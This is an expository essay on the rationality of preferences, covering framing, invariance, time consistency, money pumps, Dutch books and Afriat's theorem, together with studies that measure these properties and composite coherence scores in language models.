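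These two tests can disagree, especially when wording carries information. A coach who says a player misses 60 percent of his shots probably thinks less of him than a coach who says he makes 40 percent. A listener who picks up the hint is being sensible, even though the statistics are equivalent. The doctor might likewise suspect that a hospital which reports deaths is trying to warn her. To test her for invariance, a researcher would have to rule out that suspicion, perhaps by telling her that a coin toss decided the wording.

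Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, makes the bolder claim that some framing effects are rational even when people know that the two descriptions refer to the same thing. One of his examples is Macbeth, who would rather do his duty to the king than murder him, but would rather bravely take the throne than do his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne means murdering the king. On Bermúdez's view, each description draws attention to real reasons, and someone facing a hard decision may need to consider both.

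How incoherent this makes Macbeth depends on what counts as an option. If options are acts, he has two and prefers each to the other. If options are acts under a description, he has three and ranks them transitively. But this defence needs a limit on how finely options can be divided, as does the traveller's distinction between two ways of staying at home.

A critic can accept that Macbeth should consider the murder under both descriptions and still deny that he should end up with both preferences. The act has the same features whatever he calls it. Once he has thought about loyalty and ambition, he should arrive at one preference if he can weigh those features against each other. If he can't, he has a preferential gap, like the tenant's between a quiet flat and a bright one. Other people also often choose the description, so if Macbeth does whatever the last speaker's wording favours, that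 speaker has made the decision for him.

The dispute seems to depend on whether the different descriptions of a choice can be translated into a neutral one. Tversky and Kahneman note that people would satisfy invariance if they converted every version of a problem into one standard form, as the assistant does with his figures. For the treatments, this conversion takes only subtraction. It is much less obvious what the standard form of Macbeth's choice would be, or who could write it without taking sides. Bermúdez's defence is therefore most plausible for conflicts of value, and offers the doctor little help.

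### Kinds of invariance

An agent can be sensitive to one feature of a question and indifferent to the rest. Each of these agents has a single weakness:

| What changes | Agent whose choice changes |
|---|---|
| Wording | The doctor with her two formats |
| Labels | Someone who always picks the option called A |
| Position | A shopper who takes the first acceptable item on the list |
| Method of asking | A traveller who chooses flights by comfort but prices them by distance |
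| Other options on the menu | A diner who considers only the two most famous wines |

The diner example adapts Salant and Rubinstein's example of limited attention to a choice of wine. Suppose she likes Z best, then Y, then X, but X is the most famous and Z the least. Offered any two wines, she considers both and picks the one she likes better. Her choices between pairs follow one ranking, and changes in wording, label or position don't affect them. But when all three are on the menu, she considers only the two most famous, X and Y, and picks Y. Adding X, the wine she likes least, makes her switch from Z to Y. A test that offers two options at a time cannot detect this switch.

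If option A always comes first, an experiment also can't distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position. *Do large language models rank moral values?* varied the order of its scenes, while Buchanan and Foster studied letters, so the two results may not concern the same weakness.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports the effects of option order and label style separately. The researchers asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Some prompts gave no time horizon, and others gave one of nine, from a month to fifty years, as the point at which the outcome would matter. The researchers also varied the order of the options, their labels (a and b, or x and y) and the description of the situation, for a total of 960 prompts per model. At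 each horizon, 48 pairs of prompts differ only in order. The table gives the share of these pairs in which each of four models chose the same option both times.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 31% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 65% | 100% | 98% |
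| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With a two-year horizon, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, picked whichever option came first in every pair, so reversing the order always changed its choice. Changing the letters used as labels made almost no difference. Pooling the two orders would make the model look indifferent between the options. With no horizon or a ten-year one, order hardly affected its choices. A score for order invariance therefore describes a model's answers to particular questions and may not carry over to others on the same subject.

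The direction of the bias varies too. With no horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the later payment every time it was listed second but only 23 percent of the time it was listed first, so it tended to favour the second option. A model can also be fairly consistent in making a bad choice. With a horizon of five years, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer in 83 percent of pairs, but 92 percent of its choices were for the payment that would arrive five years too late.

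Film preferences allow a comparison between rewording a question and repeating it. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* tested eight models on choices between pairs drawn from 200 films. When the researchers repeated a question ten times at a temperature of zero, the models gave their usual answer at least 95.9 percent of the time on average, and three models never varied. The researchers then compared whole rankings, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is around 0 when they are unrelated.

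| Comparison | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, separate runs | Eight | 0.831 to 0.925 |
| "Prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste" | Four larger models | 0.843 to 0.884 |
| Those wordings against a recommendation for a general audience | Four larger models | About 0.26 to 0.31 |

The first two ranges overlap almost completely. Switching between the three questions about taste apparently changed the rankings little more than repeating the experiment did. Without the first row, a correlation of 0.85 between wordings might look like evidence of a wording effect.

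Claude Haiku 4.5 always gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a question, but its rankings from separate runs had the lowest average correlation, 0.831. Each run used only 4,000 comparisons, out of nearly 20,000 possible pairs, and put the two films in each pair in random order. The ranking could therefore change with the selection of pairs, or with the order of the films if the model tended to favor the first or second one listed.

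### Two ways of asking for a price

Changing the method of asking is more drastic than rewording. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate a person's preferences from a short description, as a shopping or booking assistant might. They asked each model for dollar values in two ways.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $500 for flight X and $420 for flight Y, and the airline charges $450 for X and $350 for Y. X is then worth $50 more than its price and Y $70 more, so Y is the better offer by $20. The researchers also asked directly how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the two equally attractive. To be consistent, the model should answer that Y's price would have to rise by $20.

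Six models answered 300 such questions about flights, flats and hotel rooms, 15 times each. The researchers compared the two methods on 48 pairs of offers per model:

| Model | Methods gave different amounts | Methods favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 48 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 |

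The table counts only differences too large to explain by random variation between answers. The methods gave clearly opposite rankings in at most an eighth of the pairs, so most of the disagreement was about amounts. A model can rank offers consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. GPT-5.5 is the clearest example, with 40 disagreements about amounts and one clear reversal.

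The amounts were not always consistent even within one method. If a model's answers imply that Y is better than X by $20, and Z is better than Y by $30, then Z should be better than X by $50. This requirement is stronger than transitivity, which requires only that Z be better than X by some amount. Ford and colleagues made 96 such checks for each model. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 66 and Qwen 3.6 27B failed six, but the direct comparison and the sum of the two steps clearly favoured opposite offers in no more than four checks for any model.

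Qwen's low counts may be misleading. Even the single set of hotel values that best fit all its answers had a typical error of 44.9 percent of the average price, the largest of the six models. Qwen's repeated answers probably varied more, which would have made real differences between averages harder to detect and so helped it pass a test of invariance.

The comparison also assumes that a dollar off the price is worth the same whatever the traveller buys. This may not hold for someone on a tight budget, who might value X at $500 but be unable to spend that much. Because the researchers did not ask real travellers, the results don't show which method better reflects what a person wants. An assistant using one method may still recommend an offer that it would reject using the other.

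### Preferences that change as a date approaches

The assistant's change of mind was arbitrary, but an agent can also reverse its choices by following a fixed rule. Imagine a saver who values a payment by the formula

value = amount / (1 + delay in days).

This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*. She can have $100 on one day or $150 on the day after.

| Days until the $100 | Value of $100 | Value of $150 a day later | Choice |
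|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.09 | 12.50 | $150 |
| 5 | 16.67 | 21.43 | $150 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | $100 |

At every moment she assigns each payment a single numerical value, so her preferences are complete and transitive. Yet for more than a week she plans to wait for the $150, and when the day comes she takes the $100. This wouldn't happen if she reduced the value of a payment by the same proportion for each day of delay, because adding ten days to both delays would then shrink both values by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

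Whether the saver's preferences are persistent depends on what counts as asking her the same question again. If someone asks her every morning whether she wants $100 today or $150 tomorrow, she always takes the $100. If someone asks her every morning whether she wants $100 on 11 March or $150 on 12 March, her answer changes as the dates get closer. Each question has the same wording every day, but the first keeps the delays fixed and the second keeps the dates fixed.

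Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that make this precise. They can be stated using three questions:

1. Today: $100 today, or $150 tomorrow?
2. Today: $100 in ten days, or $150 in eleven days?
3. In ten days' time: $100 that day, or $150 the day after?

*Stationarity* requires the same answer to questions 1 and 2, because only the gap between the payments should matter. *Time invariance* requires the same answer to questions 1 and 3, where the delays are the same. *Time consistency* requires the same answer to questions 2 and 3, where the dates are the same. Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if answer 1 matches both answer 2 and answer 3, then answers 2 and 3 must match each other. No single property implies another, so the three are related in the same way as the statements about the two coins.

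| Agent | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts by a constant proportion | $150 | $150 | $150 | All three |
| The saver | $100 | $150 | $100 | Time invariance |
| Needs $100 for a concert tonight | $100 | $150 | $150 | Time consistency |
| Runs short of cash in ten days | $150 | $150 | $100 | Stationarity |

The concert-goer violates stationarity, but there is nothing obviously wrong with her preferences. Tonight is a special occasion, and in ten days she will still agree with what she says now. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example about wine and concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal, while stationarity has none. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that some economists have used "time consistency" for the stronger requirement of stationarity and time invariance together. By that definition, the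 concert-goer would be inconsistent even though she never changes her mind.

Halevy also tested how often the properties hold in practice. He asked economics students for the smallest payment they would accept a week later instead of $100 now, and instead of $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, he asked them again about $100 now. Of the 117 students in his main analysis:

- 41 gave the same amount all three times, so they satisfied all three properties.
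- 25 satisfied only stationarity.
- 15 satisfied only time consistency.
- 12 satisfied only time invariance.
- 24 gave three different amounts and satisfied none.

The saver belongs with the 12 students who satisfied only time invariance. Nine of them became less willing to wait for distant payments, the opposite of her pattern, so only three behaved as she does. Treating amounts that differ by a dollar as equal raises the number of students who satisfied all three properties to 56, but still only three shared her pattern.

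The 25 students who satisfied only stationarity showed no sign of a problem in the first session, and only the second revealed that they had changed their minds. Some may have needed money by then, since many of the students whose answers changed over time refused to wait even for the largest payment on one of the lists. Researchers who ask about different dates in a single session are testing stationarity, and they can establish time consistency only if preferences are also time invariant.

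Studies of how language models value delayed payments also usually rely on a single session, and even within one session the result can depend on the method. *Temporal Preference Concepts* uses a discount rate, k, which multiplies the delay in the saver's formula. Her k is 1 per day, which is extremely steep. On a standard 27-choice questionnaire, people without a drug addiction had a k of about 0.013 and Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, so the model seemed about five times as patient. When the researchers instead raised or lowered the later payment in each question until the model changed its answer, its median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human figure. The human figure comes from the questionnaire, so this doesn't establish that the model is less patient than people, but it does show that the first comparison depended heavily on how the researchers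 asked.

None of these three studies of language models measures whether choices persist within a conversation. Ford and colleagues asked every question in a fresh call, with no record of earlier answers, and *Temporal Preference Concepts* leaves multi-turn conversations to future work. The film study's repeated questions measure repeatability. A model could pass all these tests and still gradually change its ranking over fifty exchanges with a user.

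Halevy did not let the students see their first answers when they answered again, because people may repeat themselves just to seem consistent. A language model normally has access to its earlier answers in a conversation, so asking it the same question at the beginning and at the end could make its preferences look more persistent than they are. A better way to measure such drift would be to run many copies of the conversation, ask the question early in half of them and late in the other half, and compare the choice probabilities. The conversation would also have to avoid anything relevant to the choice. If the user mentions halfway through that she hates flying, it is no defect for the model to stop recommending flights, because the new information is relevant to the choice.

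## When one criterion guarantees another, and when a transitive agent can still be exploited

The doctor's ranking is transitive whichever figures the hospital sends her, and the saver's is transitive on any given day. Someone who controls the format or timing of their choices can still take money from either of them. Transitivity protects an agent from such losses only when other conditions also hold, and a short proof shows which ones.

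### Why a consistent trader never loses

Suppose an agent ranks everything it might hold, and counts money as part of each holding, so that "contract A" and "contract A minus $20" are different options. Its ranking is complete and transitive, and doesn't change over time or with how the options are described. The agent knows exactly what each swap will give it, and accepts only if it prefers the new holding to the old one.

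If there are finitely many possible holdings, we can define the *utility* of each as the number of holdings that the agent ranks below it. Because the ranking is complete and transitive, the agent prefers one holding to another exactly when it has the higher utility. Every swap the agent accepts therefore gives it a holding with higher utility, so no series of swaps can leave it with something it likes less than what it started with, such as its original holding minus a fee.

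Without invariance, a holding would have a different utility under each description, and without persistence, utilities could change between swaps. Completeness matters less, because acyclicity is enough to protect an agent that trades only for what it prefers. If such an agent ended up worse off, it would prefer each holding to the one before and the original holding to the last, which is a cycle. Completeness becomes important if the agent also accepts swaps when it has no preference either way. Such a swap leaves utility unchanged for an agent with complete preferences, but the tenant, whose preferences are incomplete, could move from A-plus to B and then to A through these swaps.

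### How a transitive agent loses money

Suppose a patient ranks treatments as the doctor does and has booked surgery. A broker shows her the mortality figures and charges her $50 to switch to radiation. He then shows her the survival figures and charges her another $50 to switch back, so she ends up with surgery again and $100 poorer. Each switch raises her utility according to the figures in front of her, but no single utility function rises both times.

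The saver loses money because her preferences change as a date approaches. She holds a claim to $100 on 11 March. On 1 March, a claim to $150 on 12 March is worth $3.41 more to her, so she pays $3 to exchange them. On 11 March, the $100 is worth $25 more to her than the $150 due the next day, so she pays $20 to swap back. She ends up with her original claim and $23 less. If she had foreseen the second swap, she would have refused the first.

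An agent can also lose by valuing its possessions one at a time. Suppose an investor judges any gamble by the average square root of its prizes. She owns $348 in cash and a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The ticket is worth $25 to her, because the square roots of its prizes, 10 and 0, average 5, which is the square root of 25. A trader buys the ticket for $26. He then offers to sell her, for $348, a ticket that pays $400 if the same coin lands heads and $300 if it lands tails. That ticket is worth $348.21 by her formula, so she accepts.

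| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trades | $448 | $348 |
| After the trades | $426 | $326 |

She has lost $22 whichever way the coin lands. Her formula ranks all gambles completely and transitively, but she applied it to each item separately instead of to everything she owned. If she had compared her whole holdings, she would have refused to sell the first ticket for $26.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, call this habit *narrow bracketing*. They prove that if a narrow bracketer's aversion to a gamble changes when a fixed sum is added to every prize, as almost everyone's does, then there are two independent choices in which she will pick a combination that is worse than another available one by a sure amount of money. The investor would give up $25 of average winnings to avoid the first gamble but only $1.79 to avoid the second, and a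 trader can take almost all of the difference.

Tversky and Kahneman's pair of choices, one between a sure gain and a gamble and the other between a sure loss and a gamble, works the same way. When Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated it for small real stakes, 28 percent of participants chose the worse combination. In a survey of the US public with large hypothetical stakes, 66 percent did, but only 6 percent did when the survey listed the four combinations. In another of their examples, however, 29 percent still chose a worse combination from such a list, which Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain.

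### De Finetti's theorem

An agent may rank sure outcomes faultlessly and still lose money because of its probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which exactly one of two events, A and B, will happen, and an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B. If the agent treats these as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens and 50 cents for a similar ticket on B. When a bettor sells it both tickets, the agent pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whichever event happens.

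If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, he cannot guarantee a profit. With A weighted 0.6 and B weighted 0.4, each ticket costs exactly its average payout, so every combination of bets has an average profit of zero. If he profited in both cases, that average would be above zero.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti extended this result to any finite collection of events. His theorem, which Andrews proposes as a basis for testing language models, is that an agent's stated probabilities allow no Dutch book if and only if they extend to a *probability measure*. This is an assignment of probabilities to all combinations of the events that is never negative, gives an event that is certain a probability of 1, and makes the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens equal to the sum of their probabilities.

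If the bettor's stakes can total at most 1, the largest profit he can guarantee from a Dutch book equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest single error. For stated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Each stated probability is off by 0.05, which is also the profit the bettor makes by selling half a ticket on each event.

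A bettor who can combine only a few bets may miss an incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen and the agent gives each a probability of 0.5, so it will pay $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if that event happens. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, because the third event could be impossible, but all three tickets together cost the agent $1.50 and pay only $1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against Dutch books of limited complexity. It accordingly predicts that the benefits will carry over to new questions of the same complexity but not to more complex ones.

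### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat proved a similar theorem about purchases. Imagine a shopper who spends $12 a day on fruit:

| | Apples, per pound | Pears, per pound | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | $0.50 | $1.00 | 4 pounds of apples, 10 of pears |
| Day two | $1.00 | $0.50 | 12 pounds of apples |

The second basket would have cost her $6 on day one, and the first would have cost $9 on day two. Each day she passed up the other day's basket, although she could have bought it and had money left for more fruit.

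A basket is *directly revealed preferred* to another if a consumer bought it when the other cost no more. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that if a chain of such comparisons leads from basket X to basket Y, she never bought Y when X was strictly cheaper. By Afriat's theorem, her purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best her budget allowed.

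The theorem also provides a test that a computer can run quickly. Each purchase t needs a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for every other purchase s

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent on t).

For the shopper, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −6λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −6λ₁ − 3λ₂, which is impossible.

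### Two measures of the same failure

GARP either holds or fails, so economists have devised indices of how badly it fails. The *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI, counts a comparison between the chosen basket and another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e for which GARP holds, or the upper limit of such values if there is no largest. The shopper's CCEI is 0.75, because both of her comparisons count and form a cycle when e is above 0.75, while only one counts when e is below it.

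The *money pump index* measures what a trader could make from the cycle, as a share of her spending. If he bought each basket at the other day's prices, he would pay $15 in total, and he could sell the two baskets to her for the $24 she spent. His profit would be $9, so the index is 37.5 percent.

The two indices can disagree about whether there is a failure at all. Suppose the shopper buys the same basket as before on day two but a different one on day one:

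| Basket on day one | Its cost on day two | GARP | CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pounds of apples, 10 of pears | $9 | Fails | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 8 of apples, 8 of pears | $12 | Fails | 1 | 25% |
| 8.02 of apples, 7.99 of pears | Just over $12 | Holds | 1 | 0% |

With eight pounds of each fruit, she violates GARP but still has a CCEI of 1, the score for perfect consistency. On day two the first basket would have cost exactly what she spent, so even the slightest tightening of the budget removes the comparison. The money pump index is positive for this violation, at 25 percent, but it falls to zero when she buys a fraction of an ounce more apples and slightly fewer pears.

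Andrews considers such jumps undesirable in a penalty for training models and prefers the CCEI, which changes smoothly. He also proves that a researcher can avoid its blind spot by drawing the prices for each question independently from a continuous range. If the model spends its whole budget and bases each choice only on that question's prices and income, exact ties have probability zero, so the CCEI is 1 if and only if GARP holds.

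The meaning of a CCEI below 1 is more controversial. Researchers often describe a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example in which such a consumer could have bought the same baskets for 35 percent less. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, see no difficulty in interpreting the index. They take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that, for some utility function, the consumer could never have done better while spending 20 percent less. This claim is precise, but it is weaker than the claim that she wasted 20 percent of her income.

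Echenique also compares two shoppers who switch between the same two sets of tastes. One departs from her usual tastes in one period out of ten, while the other alternates, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. The index depends on the single worst cycle, so it does not measure how often the shoppers switch.

Money pump indices also depend on how researchers combine several cycles. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases, which form cycles worth 12.5, 20 and 25 percent of spending. The average is 19.2 percent, but the maximum is 25. Twenty-five purchases can form more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone, so researchers have usually considered only short cycles or reported the extremes. Kader instead estimates the average by sampling.

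### What the theorems leave out

De Finetti's theorem applies to probabilities and Afriat's to purchases. Andrews points out that an agent could satisfy both and still fail to connect its beliefs with its choices. Suppose an investor says that rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow. Tickets on either outcome pay $5, and a researcher asks what she would buy in two situations:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | What she would buy |
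|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $2 | $1 | 3 rain, 2 dry |
| $80 | $1 | $2 | 20 rain, 30 dry |

Her probabilities are coherent, and her purchases satisfy GARP because $8 would not have bought the larger portfolio. But unless she enjoys risk, she should buy more of the more expensive ticket only if she thinks it at least twice as likely to pay out as the cheaper one. Her first answer implies that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and her second implies the reverse. Echenique and Saito published a test in 2015 that detects this kind of conflict, but Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models.

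Neither theorem covers invariance unless the data include several wordings of the same question. If they do, differences in an agent's answers across wordings count as ordinary violations. For example, if an agent gives an event a probability of 0.5 under one wording and 0.6 under another, a bettor can buy a ticket from it at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* points out that the bettor profits even if the agent has a reason for treating the wordings differently.

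Probabilities can also be coherent on each day but conflict over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) requires a model's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance of rain on Saturday, but expects its Friday forecast to be 60 percent on average. Today it would sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 50 cents, and it expects to pay an average of 60 cents to buy the ticket back on Friday. With side bets on Friday's data, a bettor can turn this difference into a sure profit.

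Reason and colleagues show that if D is the gap between the two predictions, the bettor can take at most a share D / (1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. In this example the share is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. A model can avoid the loss without being strictly persistent. Its forecast can change a great deal on Friday, as long as the expected change, by its own current probabilities, is zero.

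### Dutch books against language models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each model received the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent: the bettor's guaranteed profit against it averaged 0.2 percent of the total stakes. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 19.9 percent. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 percent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

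These hypothetical losses also show that repeatable answers can be incoherent. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95 percent of questions the same way all five times, and averaging the five answers reduced the bettor's profit only modestly.

Adding an irrelevant note to every question made the same model considerably less coherent. The notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and one saying that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. The largest increases in profit, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user claimed not to know but guessed "around 70%". A guess like this could pull every answer towards 70 percent, including the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100 percent. If the model had treated the note as evidence about the stock, its forecasts would have moved but could have remained coherent.

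Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but giving it the company's name or a news headline made coherence worse. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also increased the profit. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt instead of in separate sessions.

Filbry and colleagues draw the same distinction and treat coherence within one conversation as the weaker requirement. Which requirement matters depends on how the forecasts are used. A user who asks for all the forecasts at once may get a coherent set, but a bettor who can open many conversations can still combine answers from different ones.

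### Calibration without coherence

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 70 percent of the claims it gives a 70 percent probability turn out to be true. Calibration does not guarantee coherence. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it would give the same confidence to each of three rival answers, a bettor could sell it tickets on all three for $1.80, although the tickets together pay at most $1.

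In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, an ICML workshop paper, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested models on two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. A model should be at least as confident about the second step, once it has the director's name, as about the whole question. When they measured confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, a Qwen model violated this requirement on 31 percent of questions. When they asked the same model to state its confidence, the rate was only 4.9 percent, mainly because its stated confidence was nearly always close to certainty.

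The 31 percent figure is hard to interpret. With 16 samples, some reversals will occur by chance, and the frequency of an answer may not match the probability the model would assign to it. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation could come from how confidence was measured rather than from the model's beliefs.

They conclude that common methods of improving calibration leave structural violations unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. In one test, they checked whether confidence in the whole question equalled confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second, given the first. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with additional training on human feedback was better calibrated than the original, but its errors on this test were 15 percent larger. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22 percent and its errors on this test by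 41 percent, but barely reduced its sensitivity to rewording, from 0.498 to 0.488.

Training against incoherence directly seems to work better. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, an extended version of this work, Matta, Naphade and Zou penalised a model for allowing four kinds of Dutch book. This improved its structural coherence more than training it to minimise squared forecasting error did, including on data unlike the training data.

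### The ten pairs

No criterion follows from the other four combined. If the professor, the tenant, the doctor and the assistant never trade, nobody can exploit them. The professor then fails only transitivity, the tenant only completeness, the doctor only invariance and the assistant only stability. In the fifth example, a man's preferences satisfy all four of those criteria, but he can be exploited because he accepts every offer out of politeness.

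All five examples depend on a difference between what people prefer and what they do. If the polite man traded only for holdings he preferred, the no-loss proof would apply to him.

In the table, an agent meets the fifth criterion if nobody can exploit it. The last column gives an assumption under which one criterion does guarantee the other, sometimes in combination with further criteria.

| Pair | Meets only the first | Meets only the second | What restores a link |
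|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive, complete | Tenant | Professor | Nothing |
| Transitive, invariant | Doctor | Employer | If one transitive ranking must cover all wordings, choices can't reverse between them |
| Transitive, stable | Colleague | Employer | If one transitive ranking must cover all repetitions and dates, choices can't reverse between them |
| Transitive, unexploitable | Saver | Professor who never trades | Transitivity protects an agent that meets the other conditions of the no-loss proof |
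| Complete, invariant | Doctor | Tenant | Nothing |
| Complete, stable | Assistant | Tenant who always answers "I can't compare them" | Nothing |
| Complete, unexploitable | Professor who judges each swap alone | Tenant who follows the Caprice Rule | With transitivity, completeness protects an agent that also accepts swaps it has no preference against |
| Invariant, stable | Assistant | Doctor | If every repetition uses a new wording, only invariant choices can be repeatable |
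| Invariant, unexploitable | Saver | Doctor who never trades | If an agent pays for each preference and a trader chooses the wording, only invariance prevents a loss |
| Stable, unexploitable | Agent with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 | Assistant who never trades | If an agent pays for each preference without looking ahead and a trader knows when its ranking will reverse, only persistence prevents a loss |

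## Why composite coherence scores can rank the same models in opposite orders

Since no criterion follows from the other four, anyone who wants a single number for coherence has to decide how much each criterion should count. Suppose a researcher scores models X and Y on each criterion, multiplies the scores by positive weights and adds the results to get a *composite score*. If X does better on one criterion and Y on another, some weights put X ahead and others put Y ahead.

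### The weight at which the order flips

With two criteria, let X lead by a on one and Y lead by b on the other. If X's better criterion gets weight w and Y's gets 1 − w, X has the higher composite when wa > (1 − w)b, or equivalently when

w > b / (a + b).

In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, for example, GPT-4o scores 0.096 higher than Llama 3.1 8B on completeness but 0.619 lower on the test that adds an inferior third portfolio. GPT-4o scores higher on a weighted average of the two only if completeness gets more than 0.619 / (0.096 + 0.619), or about 87 percent, of the weight.

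The argument extends to any number of criteria. If X leads Y by a on one criterion and trails by at most d on any other, we can give that criterion a weight of 1 − e and divide the remaining e among the rest. X's composite is then higher than Y's by at least (1 − e)a − ed, which is positive whenever e is smaller than a / (a + d). The same method, applied to a criterion on which Y leads, gives weights that put Y ahead.

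X is safe from reversal only if it *dominates* Y, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The twelve models in the portfolio experiment form 66 pairs, and one model dominates the other in only ten of them. Some of these cases depend on rounding. Ministral 3 dominates both Qwen 3 models and Gemma 4 to three decimals but not to four, where its completeness is 0.9995 and theirs is 1.0000.

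The proof does not show that the weights needed for a reversal are reasonable. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B ranks first among the twelve models only if transitivity gets more than 96 percent of the weight on the indices that vary. Nobody would choose such weights without a special reason. Composites are a practical problem because ordinary choices also reverse the order.

### Two rankings of the same twelve models

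Buchanan and Foster drew their portfolios from a grid of 170, with expected returns from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent. For the seven models with public weights, they read off the *logits*, the scores a model gives each possible next word, which the temperature setting then turns into probabilities. For the five proprietary models, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They calculated six indices, each from 0 to 1. Two are completeness and transitivity. Of the other four, *label invariance* comes from the test with one portfolio under two letters, and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, comes from the test with an inferior third portfolio. *Monotonicity* is the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. *Continuity* measures whether preference passes through indifference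 as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other four indices and two ranks for each model, one based on its average of completeness and transitivity and the other on its average of label invariance and IIA.

| Model | Completeness | Transitivity | Rank on these two | Label invariance | IIA | Rank on these two |
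|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 1.000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 11 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 3 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.986 | 6 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 7 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 12 |
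| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 1.000 | 8 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.957 | 9 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.994 | 10 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.857 | 11 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 1.000 | 12 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 3 |

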